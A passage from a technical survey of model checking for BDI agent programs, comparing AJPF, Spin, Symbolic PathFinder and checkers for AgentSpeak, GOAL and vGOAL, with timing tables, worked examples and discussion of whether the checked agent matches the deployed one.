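This check took 3 seconds and used 229 megabytes of memory. Another table in the same paper lists 1 second, 235 megabytes and four states for the simple aircraft. A more elaborate version had 22 plans divided between the aircraft and an air traffic controller. AJPF checked that version in 3 seconds over 33 states, and the largest extension of it in 13 seconds over 343 states.

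### Where the time goes

The early experiments took much longer for their size. JPF has since become much faster, so their absolute times are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show what makes this kind of checking slow.

Bordini and colleagues compared unmodified JPF with AJPF by using each to check whether a single agent with the goal of picking up an object eventually does so.

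| | JPF | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 min 3 s | 4 s |
| States visited | 11,080 | 11 |
| Bytecode instructions | 235,599,025 | 1,051,314 |
| Maximum memory | 59 MB | 26 MB |

The paper reports a speed-up of more than 150 times, but its printed times give a factor of about 106. Most of the gain came from atomic sections, stretches of code in which JPF does not explore thread switches. Even a single agent needs two threads, one for itself and one for its environment, and unmodified JPF explored many orderings of their low-level steps that made no difference to the agent. Making the start-up code atomic cut typical checking times by 30 to 40%, because JPF otherwise ran that code repeatedly as it backtracked.

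AJPF visited only 11 states, but it executed about 96,000 bytecode instructions per state. Some of these ran during start-up, so a typical transition takes fewer. Even so, a single transition can involve matching every plan against the agent's beliefs, updating its intentions and running the environment model.

A larger experiment in Dennis and colleagues' 2011 paper shows the effect on speed. Two robots cleared two pieces of garbage from a grid of 25 squares. One robot found the garbage and carried it to the other, which burned it. Earlier work had checked a version of this scenario in the agent language AgentSpeak, using both Spin and a JPF-based checker. Dennis and colleagues rewrote it in Gwendolen and checked the same property, that the first robot eventually intends to continue its search while believing it is checking the squares. The last column of the table gives the time divided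 by the number of states.

| Checker | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| Earlier JPF-based checker | 236,946 | 18 hours | 0.27 seconds |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

AJPF explored the fewest states, but it took about 7,000 times as long as Spin on each one. The comparison between the two JPF-based checkers is less reliable because JPF had changed in the meantime, but the gap between AJPF and Spin is far too large for such changes to explain. Spin generates and compiles a C program that performs the search, whereas AJPF runs an interpreter for the agent language on a virtual machine that runs inside another.

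One way to make checking more efficient is to run selected methods on the ordinary Java virtual machine instead of JPF's. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues tried this with the algorithm that matches the variables in a plan to actual values, but their results were inconclusive. MCAPL (Model Checking Agent Programming Languages) is the framework that contains AIL and AJPF. Its current code, in the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository, has a folder of replacement methods that run natively during checking for greater efficiency.

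JPF also has more work to do because each state is large. Its snapshot covers the objects in memory and the call stack of every thread, including the interpreter's internal data, and JPF must process all of this to check whether the state is new. The simple aircraft example needed 235 megabytes for only four states. Memory use peaked at 429 megabytes for the version with 167 states and was 305 megabytes for the one with 343, so more states did not always require more memory. Time was usually the more serious problem. The slow examples in the 2011 paper all had fewer than 500,000 states, a number Spin can often handle in minutes or less.

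Adding agents multiplies the number of states, because JPF must consider the different orders in which they can act. Dennis and colleagues tested this with an auction and with a contract net, in which a manager offers a task to other agents and accepts a proposal from one that can do it. In the auction they checked that the highest bidder eventually believed it had won, and in the contract net that the manager eventually believed its goals were achieved. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents in both.

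The size of the search also depends on the property being checked. In a contract net with three bidding agents and one task, checking that one of two agents eventually has the task as a goal required 79 states. Checking that a certain agent eventually acts on the goal whenever it has it required 281. The second search is larger because the checker can't abandon a path the first time the agent acts, as it can when an event only has to happen once, and must keep looking for later points where the agent has the goal but might not act on it.

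### Whether the checked agent is the deployed agent

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the result applies to the real program. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose using a BDI agent to make high-level decisions for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. One benefit they see in Gwendolen is that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation.

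This claim is largely right for Gwendolen. The language has an AIL interpreter, so a developer can use the same agent program and interpreter for checking and deployment. But execution still differs in some ways. The MCAPL Project notes that normal operation does not use the replacement methods in its native-code folder. A mistake in one of them could therefore make the checked behaviour differ from the deployed behaviour.

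Atomic sections create a less obvious difference. The developers placed them on the basis that the order of low-level steps inside them could not affect the agent, but an ordinary virtual machine may switch threads there. A thread switch of this kind caused the Remote Agent's deadlock. If the interpreter or the environment code contained a similar fault inside an atomic section, AJPF would miss it. AJPF is therefore better suited to finding errors in an agent's plans than in the Java code that carries them out.

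The claim is weaker for languages that have other interpreters. AIL's designers optimised it for fast checking rather than fast execution, which gives developers a reason to deploy on a standard interpreter. Dennis and colleagues' GOAL interpreter lacked an equivalence proof, but they believed the work needed to produce one was not insurmountable.

Even a proof might not settle the matter, because GOAL's definition does not specify which action an agent should choose when several are possible. AIL takes the first applicable plan unless the interpreter's developer specifies another rule. If a GOAL interpreter used this default, AJPF would never examine runs that begin with another plan, as with the cleaning robot's two matching plans, even though an equally faithful interpreter could produce those runs. To cover all of them, the interpreter used for checking would have to treat plan selection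 as a choice point, which would enlarge the search.

A developer could instead avoid the mismatch between interpreters by connecting the deployed interpreter directly to AJPF. This requires an interpreter written in Java, a definition of its beliefs and goals, and a way to identify its reasoning steps. Dennis and colleagues considered this for JACK, a Java framework for BDI agents. They expected efficiency problems that might make full verification impossible even for small programs, because JACK's code lacks AIL's atomic sections and aids to state matching.

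The framework is still available and maintained. *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), version 7, was released in July 2024 with its development status listed as "Active". Its acknowledgements list British research grants on robots for nuclear sites and space, among others. As of April 2026, the project's repository included Gwendolen, a variant for autonomous space software, another for ethical reasoning and an implementation of GOAL. The project was accepting bug reports and contributions, with Louise Dennis at the University of Manchester as the contact. A technical note from NIST, the US standards institute, documents Gwendolen's software architecture from the agent language down to JPF.

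## Symbolic execution: what the term means and what it costs

In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis and colleagues, who developed AJPF, write that it is slow because program model checkers use symbolic execution to build the model they analyse. They then describe the bottleneck as "executing all possible paths through the Java program". Most people who work on program analysis use "symbolic execution" for a narrower technique, which has its own computational demands and which standard JPF does not use. A developer who took the explanation literally might look for a faster constraint solver, which would not speed up AJPF.

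### Two meanings of one term

In the strict sense, symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs. *A survey of new trends in symbolic execution for software testing* (Păsăreanu and Visser, 2009) describes the state of such a run as the current position in the program, the values of the variables (written as expressions over the symbols) and a path condition. The path condition is a formula that collects all the conditions the inputs must meet for the program to take this path.

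The path condition starts as "true". When the program reaches a branch that depends on a symbol, the tool follows both sides, adding the branch's condition to the path condition on one side and its negation on the other. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, then checks each new path condition. If no values satisfy it, the path is impossible and the tool drops it. If values exist, the solver can supply an example, which a developer can use as a test input.

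Dennis and colleagues use "symbolic execution" to mean running a program on ordinary values along every path that its choice points allow. JPF does this in its standard form. In *Symbolic PathFinder* (2010), Păsăreanu and Rungta write that JPF's core "executes the program concretely", and that their extension, Symbolic PathFinder (SPF), replaces this with a symbolic interpretation. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model Checker for Java Programs* (2007) classes JPF as an explicit-state checker and lists symbolic execution as a separate capability. Visser and colleagues (2002) mentioned symbolic execution in the strict sense only to explain why they didn't need it when replaying a suspected error on the original code. The programs they checked took no unknown input and had a single initial state, so running the path was enough.

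AJPF's treatment of random numbers also suggests that it is not a strict symbolic executor. To simulate a sensor that works 90% of the time, an ordinary Java program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with 0.9. Dennis and colleagues could not let JPF branch on that number, because a 64-bit floating-point number would give it 2⁶⁴ choices, or about 18 billion billion. They instead made JPF branch on the position in the list of outcomes, which gives one branch for a working sensor and one for a failure. A strict symbolic executor would not have needed this workaround, because it would represent the number by a symbol, R, and follow one path where R ≤ 0.9 and another where R > 0.9.

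Some model checkers are also called "symbolic", which can add to the confusion. These tools, such as SMV and PRISM, store whole sets of states as compact formulas, but they start from a model and don't run a program on symbols. Spin and JPF store states one by one.

### An altitude and three percepts

Suppose an aircraft's program contains this guard, where the altitude is a 32-bit whole number:

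```
if (altitude < 500)  climb();
else                 cruise();
```

Suppose a program tests whether a 32-bit altitude is below 500. A checker that enumerates inputs has to try 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, which would take about five days at the 10,000 states per second that JPF reached in 2002. State matching would not save this time. Even if the program discards the altitude after the test, leaving only two distinct states, the checker has to run every value before it can match the results. A symbolic executor represents the altitude as a symbol A and needs only two path conditions, A < 500 and A ≥ 500.

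A developer using JPF would avoid the five days by choosing a few altitudes by hand, say 400 and 600. Suppose the programmer mistyped the guard as "altitude <= 500", and the developer adds an assertion that the aircraft climbs only below 500. Both chosen altitudes pass. The symbolic executor reaches the assertion with the condition A ≤ 500 and uses the solver to check whether the assertion can fail there. It fails only if A ≥ 500 as well, so the solver returns 500, the only altitude that exposes the mistake.

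Symbolic execution can lose its advantage when the inputs are small and the program runs for a long time. Take an agent that reads three true/false percepts in each of ten reasoning cycles. Each cycle offers 2³ = 8 combinations, so there are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 paths. Suppose new percepts overwrite old ones and the agent otherwise keeps track only of which of five mission phases it is in. It can then be in at most 5 × 8 = 40 states. With state matching, the checker tries eight continuations from each state and executes at most 320 transitions. Once it finds no new states, the result covers runs of any length, not just ten cycles.

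A symbolic executor would give the agent 30 true/false symbols, three for each cycle. If the program tests all three percepts every cycle, each cycle again splits a path into eight, and without state matching the tool has the same 1.07 billion paths to explore. Testing only one percept per cycle reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, which is manageable but still far more than 40 states.

| Method | One guard on a 32-bit altitude | Three percepts in each of ten cycles |
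|---|---|---|
| Actual values, no state matching | 4,294,967,296 executions | 1,073,741,824 paths |
| Actual values with state matching | 4,294,967,296 executions | At most 320 transitions between 40 states |
| Symbols, no state matching | 2 paths | Up to 1,073,741,824 paths |

The limit of 40 states depends on what the agent stores. Adding a counter for the ten cycles would raise it to 400. If the agent kept a log of every percept, no two histories would match, and the checker would have to explore more than a billion states. AJPF therefore ignores bookkeeping data when it compares states.

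BDI programs are often more like the second example than the first. Their guards test whether the agent holds a belief such as "low", which other code has already derived from the altitude. The developer has then divided the altitudes into two cases by hand, as the two path conditions would, and AJPF needs only two branches. But AJPF may not check the conversion itself, so it could miss a mistake at exactly 500.

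### How Symbolic PathFinder runs a program on symbols

SPF keeps JPF's search and changes the meaning of individual instructions. In standard JPF, the bytecode instruction for addition adds two numbers from memory and stores the sum. SPF's version stores the expression X + Y if either number is symbolic, and otherwise behaves normally. At a conditional jump that depends on a symbol, SPF creates a choice point with two options, extends the path condition for each and calls the solver. If the solver finds the condition unsatisfiable, JPF backtracks. JPF still explores the orders in which threads can run, as it does for ordinary values.

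Păsăreanu, Mehlitz and colleagues (2008), in *Combining Unit-level Symbolic Execution and System-level Concrete Execution for Testing NASA Software*, illustrate this with a short program that subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger and asserts that the result is above zero:

```
if (x > y)  result = x - y;
else        result = y - x;
assert (result > 0);
```

A run with x = 2 and y = 1 passes. Symbolic execution finds four combinations of branch and outcome:

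| Branch | Outcome of the assertion | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| X > Y | X − Y > 0, so it passes | Yes |
| X > Y | X − Y ≤ 0, so it fails | No, according to the paper |
| X ≤ Y | Y − X > 0, so it passes | Yes |
| X ≤ Y | Y − X ≤ 0, so it fails | Yes, when X = Y |

The fourth row is a genuine error, because the programmer forgot that the numbers could be equal. The second row is impossible in ordinary arithmetic but can occur in Java, because a Java integer has only 32 bits and wraps around when it overflows. If x is 2,147,483,647 and y is −1, x is larger, but x − y is −2,147,483,648 and the assertion fails. A solver that uses unlimited whole numbers will miss this. Symbolic execution takes the real program as input, but the solver's arithmetic is a model of the machine's, and fidelity depends on how well the two match. Solvers whose operations use a fixed number of bits avoid the mismatch,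 but in 2010 Păsăreanu and Rungta described SPF's support for such operations as preliminary.

### Where strict symbolic execution spends its effort

JPF spends most of its time running bytecode, but a symbolic executor also has to solve a formula whenever a path splits. Păsăreanu and Visser suggest that the main challenge may be finding solvers that suit the program's data and can handle enough constraints. SPF therefore has a common interface to several solvers, including Choco for whole and real numbers and IASolver for functions such as sine. With some solvers, SPF can send just the newest condition instead of the whole formula, but only if it explores paths depth-first.

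No algorithm can decide every condition that multiplies whole-number variables together, so every solver fails on some formulas. When the solver cannot decide a formula, the JPF-based tool in Anand, Păsăreanu and Visser's *Symbolic Execution with Abstraction* backtracks as if the path were impossible. Every error the tool reports is therefore real, but it may skip paths that the program can take.

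*Symbolic execution with mixed concrete-symbolic solving* (Păsăreanu, Rungta and Visser, 2011) describes a way to recover some of the skipped paths by splitting the path condition in two. Suppose the condition is X > 3 and Y = f(X), where f is a library function that the solver cannot analyze. The tool solves X > 3 first and gets, say, X = 4. It then runs the real function on 4, and if the result is 17, the remaining condition becomes Y = 17, which is easy to satisfy. The method can still fail if the first value of X doesn't satisfy the rest of the condition. If the path also required f(X) to be below 10, for example, the tool would have to try another X.

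Loops multiply the paths. Suppose the aircraft climbs 10 metres at a time until it is no longer below 500 metres:

```
while (altitude < 500)  altitude = altitude + 10;
```

The loop doesn't run if the aircraft starts at 500 or above, runs once if it starts between 490 and 499, twice if it starts between 480 and 489, and so on. If the altitude can't be negative, this makes 51 paths, each with its own condition. Without that restriction, a symbolic executor would also explore starting altitudes down to about minus two billion and find over 200 million paths. A loop whose length depends on an input with no upper limit has infinitely many paths. The user therefore has to give SPF a maximum search depth, and longer runs go unchecked. Păsăreanu and Visser explain that to prove a property for all lengths, someone has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after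 every pass.

State matching often cuts off loops in an explicit-state search, but it is much harder with symbolic states. Each symbolic state stands for a set of ordinary states, so testing for identical data is not enough. Suppose the checker has explored "climbing, with A < 500" and now reaches "climbing, with A < 300". The formulas differ, but there is nothing new to explore because every altitude below 300 is also below 500. To detect this, the checker has to prove that A < 300 implies A < 500, and it may have to attempt such a proof for many stored states. These comparisons are undecidable in general when the data have no upper limit, so SPF does not require state matching.

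Anand and colleagues tested matching on a Java method that searches a linked list for the first number above a given value v. After one pass, the path condition is that the first number is at most v. After two passes, it is that the first two numbers are at most v, and so on without end. No state falls within an earlier one, because each describes a longer list. They then merged neighbouring list elements into one summary element wherever no local variable pointed to them. With this change, states began to match after a few passes, and the search ended, having found that the method never follows a null reference. In general, this kind of merging can make the checker stop too early and miss real behaviour, although it missed none here.

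Inputs with an internal structure add yet more branching. SPF can handle a list without a length set in advance, because it leaves each link undefined until the program first uses it. It then tries an empty link, a link to a new element, and a link back to each existing element. A list with one known element therefore has three options for its first link. If the program moves on to a new second element, the next link has four options, since it could lead back to either element. A precondition that rules out circular lists reduces both counts to two.

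Symbolic execution can still be fast. Păsăreanu and Rungta report that SPF found two deadlocks and a data race in an old version of Java's Vector class. Each search covered about 7,200 lines of code and between 1,370 and 3,120 states, and took 5 to 8 seconds. But they acknowledge that SPF scales badly because its search is exhaustive and depends on constraint solving.

### NASA's Onboard Abort Executive

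SPF's best-documented early success was on the Onboard Abort Executive, a prototype for NASA's Crew Exploration Vehicle, later named Orion. The program monitored the spacecraft during ascent, decided whether an abort was needed and picked the abort mode safest for the astronauts. It could also start the abort automatically.

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed a Java model of this software with about 600 lines and 65 inputs, such as altitude and pressures inside the rocket. Even if each input could only be true or false, they would have about 37 billion billion combinations. The program reads its inputs, checks whether they break any flight rule, works out which aborts are possible and selects the highest-ranked one. It is well suited to symbolic execution because it has complicated conditions on many numbers and each decision needs only a short sequence of steps.

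The team wrote the safety requirements into the code as assertions. For example, the program had to choose an abort mode if and only if a flight rule was broken. At first SPF also generated tests that broke several rules at once, which the prototype was not designed to handle, so the team made JPF backtrack whenever a path broke a second rule.

| Method | Effort | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Under 1 minute of computing | About 200 tests, covering all flight rules and aborts |
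| Engineers writing tests by hand | More than 20 hours | Some combinations of rules and aborts missing |
| Random testing | Not stated | A few flight rules and no aborts |

A typical test required the solver to satisfy a path condition with 70 to 85 clauses. Random testing did badly because random values for 65 inputs are very unlikely to meet that many conditions together. The comparison with the engineers is less straightforward, because the minute SPF took doesn't include the time people spent preparing the Java code, the assertions and the limits on the inputs.

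While generating the tests, SPF found a case in which the program broke a flight rule but selected no abort, and the developers corrected it. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center then ran the tests on the next version of the software, and one test exposed a serious design error. Fixing it required changes to several other modules. For a later version that could also predict which aborts would soon be available, SPF generated about 300 tests in under two minutes.

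The first tests included a spacecraft travelling at 24,000 feet per second at an altitude of zero. The team added preconditions to exclude such cases. Some came from specialists, and others from the lowest and highest values in flight simulations, with a margin on either side. Păsăreanu and colleagues warn that limits derived from simulations can hide some of the program's behaviour. This is a particular concern for abort software, which has to handle flights outside the normal range. The results also do not cover flights that break two rules at once, which might well happen in a real emergency.

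In this project, too, the checker examined a version of the software prepared for analysis. But a generated test is a set of input values and an expected output, so the engineers could run it on later versions of the software without repeating the analysis. A proof about the Java model would have been harder to apply to those versions.

### Symbolic execution for agents

Researchers at NASA Ames also applied symbolic methods to a language for writing plans. They combined the language's grammar with symbolic constraints to generate hundreds of plans for K9, an experimental rover, and used these to test the executive that carried them out. The unknown input was the plan itself, whereas AJPF starts with a fixed set of plans and varies the agent's surroundings.

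Work on Brahms, an agent language for modelling people and machines, has used JPF in the ordinary way. *Using Java Pathfinder to Reason about Agent Systems* (Raimondi, 2015) includes part of the Brahms Java simulator's code, which draws a random whole number from 0 to 98 when handling an update with a given certainty. If JPF branches on that draw, it has 99 options to explore. Strict symbolic execution would need only two if the program just checks whether the number is below the certainty.

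Running a whole BDI agent on symbols would be harder, because the interpreter's own Java code would branch on them before any plan did. For example, AIL stores an agent's beliefs in a standard order. If sorting three beliefs required comparing three unknown numbers, there could be six orders, each with its own path condition, and none would matter to the agent's decisions. Strings would be another difficulty, because SPF's support for them was also preliminary in 2010.

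SPF's mixed mode limits symbolic execution to part of a program. It can run the program on actual values until it reaches a chosen method, make only that method's inputs symbolic and stop when the method returns. A developer could use this mode on the code that converts an altitude into the belief "low", and use AJPF to check what the agent does with the belief. SPF, the better tool for finding the mistake at 500, would then find it, and AJPF would keep the state matching that makes long runs manageable.

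Symbolic tools for Java are still in active development. The annual Competition on Software Verification runs them on a common set of programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, by Beyer and Strejček (2026), counts 11 Java verifiers and 1,731 Java tasks in this year's competition. The tasks have also become broader. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (2025) describes a new trial category of 673 tasks in which tools had to determine whether a program could end in a runtime exception.

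SPF is no longer a regular competitor, and SoSy-Lab (2026) lists both it and JDart, another symbolic executor, as running outside the competition. Java Ranger, which extends SPF by merging some paths, did compete and tied with SWAT, another tool based on symbolic execution, for the best score on checking assertions. JBMC, a bounded model checker, had the best overall score. It unrolls loops a limited number of times and turns the resulting program into one large formula for a solver. These tools take ordinary Java programs, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would handle a BDI interpreter and the agent program it runs.

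## AgentSpeak, GOAL and CAN: checkers built around an agent language

JPF, with or without symbolic execution, treats a BDI agent as an ordinary Java program. Other researchers have built checkers for particular agent languages. Some translate the agent program into a checker's input, some generate the states with the language's own interpreter, and some encode the language's formal definition. These designs can avoid much of AJPF's overhead, but each adds a component that the developer has to trust.

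### AgentSpeak in Promela and in Java

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe two automatic translators for AgentSpeak, one of the best-known BDI languages. One translates into Promela for Spin and the other into Java for JPF. Both start from AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version that keeps the number of states finite.

Promela needs a fixed size for every data structure, so the user sets limits on the number of beliefs an agent can hold at once, events waiting for a response, plans in progress and so on. If a run exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and the check stops, so a limit that is too low cannot silently shorten the search. The Java version needs few of these limits. AgentSpeak(F) also excludes structured terms, such as route(home, dock) inside a belief, and subgoals that return a value through a variable. Instead of returning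 a value, a programmer can store it as a belief and look it up afterwards.

Promela has no strings, so the translator replaces each name with a number. It stores beliefs in a channel, Promela's message queue, which it uses as a list. The belief pos(r2,2,2), meaning that robot r2 is at square (2,2), becomes four whole numbers. Intentions are harder to translate because each one is a stack of partly executed plans. The translator gives each plan in progress an entry in an array, which holds its next step, the values of its variables and the entry of the plan that called it. A queue of entry numbers determines which plan takes the next step. When a plan reaches a subgoal, its entry number stays out of the queue until the subgoal's plan has finished.

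The reasoning cycle has four parts: reading messages, updating beliefs, choosing an event and a plan for it, and carrying out one step of an intention. Spin treats each part as indivisible but explores every possible interleaving of parts from different agents' cycles. Within a single agent, there are few alternatives to explore because, by default, the model handles events in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the program and gives intentions equal turns.

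The translator turns statements about beliefs, desires and intentions into look-ups in these data structures. An agent intends f if f is a goal somewhere in its stacks of plans, and it desires f if it intends f or f is a goal still waiting for a plan. "Does" is true of the action the environment will execute next, whereas AJPF's action statement is true of the last action performed, so the same English requirement can be true in one checker and false in the other at the same point in a run.

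The case study was an earlier version of the garbage-clearing robots that AJPF later took nine hours to check. Robot r1 searches for garbage and r2 burns it. In an early draft of the program, r1's plan for reacting to garbage had no guard. The model checker found that r1 behaved inconsistently if it passed a second dirty square while already carrying garbage. The published plan applies only while r1 believes it is searching.

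The check also exposed a fault in the requirement that whenever r1 believes there is garbage at its own position, there will eventually be garbage at r2's position. In the violating run, r1 drops the last piece beside r2, and r2 burns it before r1 updates its beliefs. r1 briefly still believes there is garbage where it stands, but none is left on the grid. The robots' plans are fine. A coarser model that updated r1's beliefs at the same time as the grid would have omitted this run.

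The property behind AJPF's nine-hour check comes from this study, and it holds. Besides the times that Dennis and colleagues compared with AJPF's, Bordini and colleagues published memory figures and a run with the garbage in fixed positions:

| | Spin | JPF |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, garbage at random positions | 210.51 MB | 366.68 MB |
| Time, random positions | 65.78 seconds | 18 h 49 min 16 s |
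| Time, garbage at two fixed positions | 5.25 seconds | 76.63 seconds |

JPF took about 15 times as long as Spin when the garbage was in fixed positions and about 1,030 times as long when the positions were random. A comparison on a small example can therefore badly understate the gap on a larger one. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of JPF, and they expected to make the check at least ten times faster by moving some of the Java classes out of JPF's virtual machine.

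Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) had given other reasons for the Java route: most developers build agents in Java, and the researchers found the Java models clearer and more natural than the Promela ones. But JPF checks the translator's Java code, not the deployed program. An AgentSpeak agent in service might run on Jason, a separate and more efficient interpreter for an extended version of the language, so a mistake in the translator could produce a proof about behaviour that Jason does not have. The user can also replace the default rules for belief revision, trust between agents and the choice of events, and any replacement has to match the deployed agent too.

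### Removing plans that cannot affect the property

A smaller agent program usually gives any checker a smaller graph to explore. In *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues introduced a property-based slicing algorithm, which removes the parts of an AgentSpeak program that cannot affect the property being checked. For one property, slicing cut the running time by 61%.

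Suppose the cleaning robot also has a plan to play a chime when it believes a person has entered the room. To check G ¬stranded, a slicer works backwards from "stranded". The robot ends up stranded if it vacuums on a low battery, so the slicer keeps the vacuum and recharge plans and the beliefs in their guards. If the chime affects none of these, the slicer can remove the chime plan and the belief about the person. If a person can come and go at any time, the full program has two versions of each state (Start, Low and Clean), one with the belief and one without, so slicing reduces the graph from six states to three.

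The chime plan would have to stay if the chime drained the battery. The analysis must account for this effect even though it occurs in the environment and isn't written in the plans. Plan order also matters, because in a language that runs the first applicable plan, deleting one plan can let a later one run in its place.

*Property-based slicing for agent verification* describes an algorithm that finds such connections with literal dependence graphs, a technique developed for slicing logic programs. The algorithm produces a slice that is stuttering-equivalent to the original program, meaning that their runs match once consecutive states with the same labels are merged. For example, the original robot might pass through "dirty, dirty, clean" because it chimes before it vacuums, while the sliced robot passes through "dirty, clean". No formula built from "always", "eventually" and "until" can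 distinguish these runs. LTL's "next" operator could, but the AgentSpeak checkers don't support it, and neither does AJPF.

A correct slice therefore preserves both proofs and violations, which the Remote Agent's hand-made abstractions did not guarantee. The guarantee covers only the property used to make the slice, so a new property may need a new slice. Slicing also saves little when the property depends on most of the program, as with "the agent eventually achieves all its goals".

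### GOAL's interpreter as the source of states

A GOAL program consists of rules for choosing the next action from the agent's beliefs and goals, rather than plans with several steps. In *Making Model Checking Feasible for GOAL*, Yang and Holvoet give an example in which an agent must rearrange seven blocks into new stacks. One rule allows the agent to move a misplaced block to the table if nothing is on top of the block. Three misplaced blocks have nothing on top of them at the start, so the agent has three possible first actions.

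*Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk, 2010) describes a checker that uses GOAL's own interpreter to work out such steps. Like AJPF, the checker searches with a Büchi automaton. It generates the graph during the search, so it can stop at the first violation without building the rest. In the abstract for a CWI talk, *Model checking GOAL agents*, Jongmans describes the core idea as reusing agent technology, whereas earlier projects reused existing model checkers.

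This design saves time because the interpreter runs as an ordinary program rather than on JPF's virtual machine. A GOAL agent's state can be described by its beliefs and goals alone, so a checker that stores only these has much less to store and compare than JPF. It also doesn't have to explore thread switches inside the interpreter.

Jongmans and colleagues compared their checker with AJPF's approach, using a GOAL interpreter built on AIL, and with a checker based on Maude, a tool that applies rewriting rules to formal terms. Their checker performed significantly better than both, even without techniques for reducing the state space. Yang and Holvoet (2024) report in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that the comparison used blocks problems with a single deterministic agent. Such an agent has only one possible next state at each step, so the test measured how efficiently the checkers produced states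 and gave little evidence of how they perform with many agents or many choices.

The developer no longer has to trust a translator. If the interpreter evaluates a rule incorrectly, the mistake appears in the graph, as it will in the deployed agent. However, the checker must restore the interpreter to an earlier state each time it backtracks. If the interpreter kept relevant information outside the part that the checker restores, some of the resulting runs would be wrong. The search also does not control the interpreter's own threads, so it could miss a fault in their timing.

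In a follow-up paper, *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (2012), Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk added property-based slicing and partial order reduction. They first had to redefine the underlying concepts, because an agent's states differ too much from those of an ordinary program. The savings in their experiments were similar to those known from conventional model checking.

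Yang and Holvoet reported in their first paper on GOAL that they had no access to this checker. They translated GOAL programs into graphs for existing tools, starting with programs that have one agent and one goal. They proved their algorithm correct, but it returns a graph only if the exploration ends at the goal. Otherwise, the developer gets no graph and therefore no counterexample.

### vGOAL and the moment of an update

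Yang and Holvoet later designed vGOAL, a variant of GOAL for automated verification. Its tool generates a graph from the agent program and passes it to NuSMV, a symbolic model checker, or to Storm, a probabilistic one. NuSMV checks formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which has operators for what happens on every run (A) and on at least one run (E). Storm checks formulas in a probabilistic version of CTL.

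Their case study has three mobile robots that carry workpieces through a warehouse. Each robot receives a list of deliveries, and the robots compete for locations that only one of them may occupy. The times below come from a 2020 laptop:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating NuSMV's input | Checking with NuSMV | Checking with Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 7 seconds |
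| Two | 22,572 | 6,320 seconds | 225 seconds | 348 seconds |
| Three | 45,743 | 25,023 seconds | 1,461 seconds | 2,153 seconds |

In the largest case, generating the graph took almost seven hours, about 94% of the total time with NuSMV, so a faster model checker would have helped little. NuSMV's compact representation of sets of states does not speed up generation, because the vGOAL tool lists every state before NuSMV runs. From the smallest case in the table to the largest, the number of states grew by a factor of 25 and the generation time by a factor of 277.

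Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, reduced this time by storing computed transitions and reusing them when an agent moves on to its next goal. The time now grows with the number of states rather than with the number of states multiplied by the number of goals. The new version was faster in all 30 scenarios they tested, which had up to three robots, but generation still took most of the time.

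The 2024 paper also describes a quick way to search for errors. It splits the largest case into three checks of single robots and eight checks in which each of the three robots has one delivery. Together these took about 24 minutes to generate and less than a minute to check. According to Yang and Holvoet's proof, any error in a small case means that the full program is faulty. But the full program can also have errors that none of the eleven checks will find, such as a conflict that arises only when one robot has started its second delivery while another is still on its first.

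The property itself can introduce a mismatch. Yang and Holvoet wanted to know whether the robots can finish without any error. For NuSMV they wrote this as EG (non-errors → EF liveness), where "liveness" marks a finished state. For Storm they wrote that the robots have a probability above zero of staying free of errors until they finish. These formulas give different answers if every route to the finish passes through a failed docking from which the robot recovers. The NuSMV formula is then true, because it allows errors on the way to the finish, while the Storm formula is false. Yang and Holvoet treat the two as equivalent, and both gave the same answers in their tests. The CTL formula E[non-errors U (non-errors ∧ liveness)], where U stands for "until", would express the intended property.

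Storm's numerical results also depend on an assumption about how the agent chooses. The tool multiplies the probabilities of the actions in each transition, treating any unspecified probability as 1, and rescales the products to add up to 1. If an agent can choose between two actions with unspecified probabilities, each gets a probability of 50%. An interpreter that always chose the first action would behave differently, so the calculated chance of success might not apply to it.

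The 2024 paper proves that the generated graph is equivalent to vGOAL's formal semantics, the rules that define what a vGOAL program may do. The graph generator also uses the interpreter's code to work out how actions change beliefs and goals. But Yang and Holvoet's *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* later reported that the interpreter and the model checker behaved differently. The interpreter made a new decision as soon as one robot finished its action, whereas the checker's graph moved to a new state only after all the robots had finished.

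Their example has two robots that travel through separate locations to the same destination, which admits one robot at a time. Robot 1 has priority if both request entry at once. In the checker's graph they always do, so Robot 1 always goes first. With the interpreter, the first robot to arrive goes first, and that may be Robot 2. The checker therefore never examined a run in which Robot 2 goes first, although the deployed system could produce one, and would have missed any error in it.

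Yang and Holvoet changed the interpreter to wait until every robot has finished, because changing the checker instead would have made the number of states grow exponentially. The interpreter now matches the checker, but fast robots have to wait for slow ones. To shorten the waits, they divided one large area of the warehouse into nine locations, so that a long journey became several short moves. In the longest run, the time spent moving fell from 26 units to 17. Both figures are for the interpreter that waits, so they don't show how much time the robots lost by waiting. The division also increased the graph from 1,186 to 2,635 states and the checking time from 41 to 219 seconds.

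The new interpreter adds a risk that if one robot stalls and reports neither success nor failure, the other robots will receive no further decisions. The checker would find this problem only if its model allowed an action that never ends.

### CAN-verify and the definition of a language

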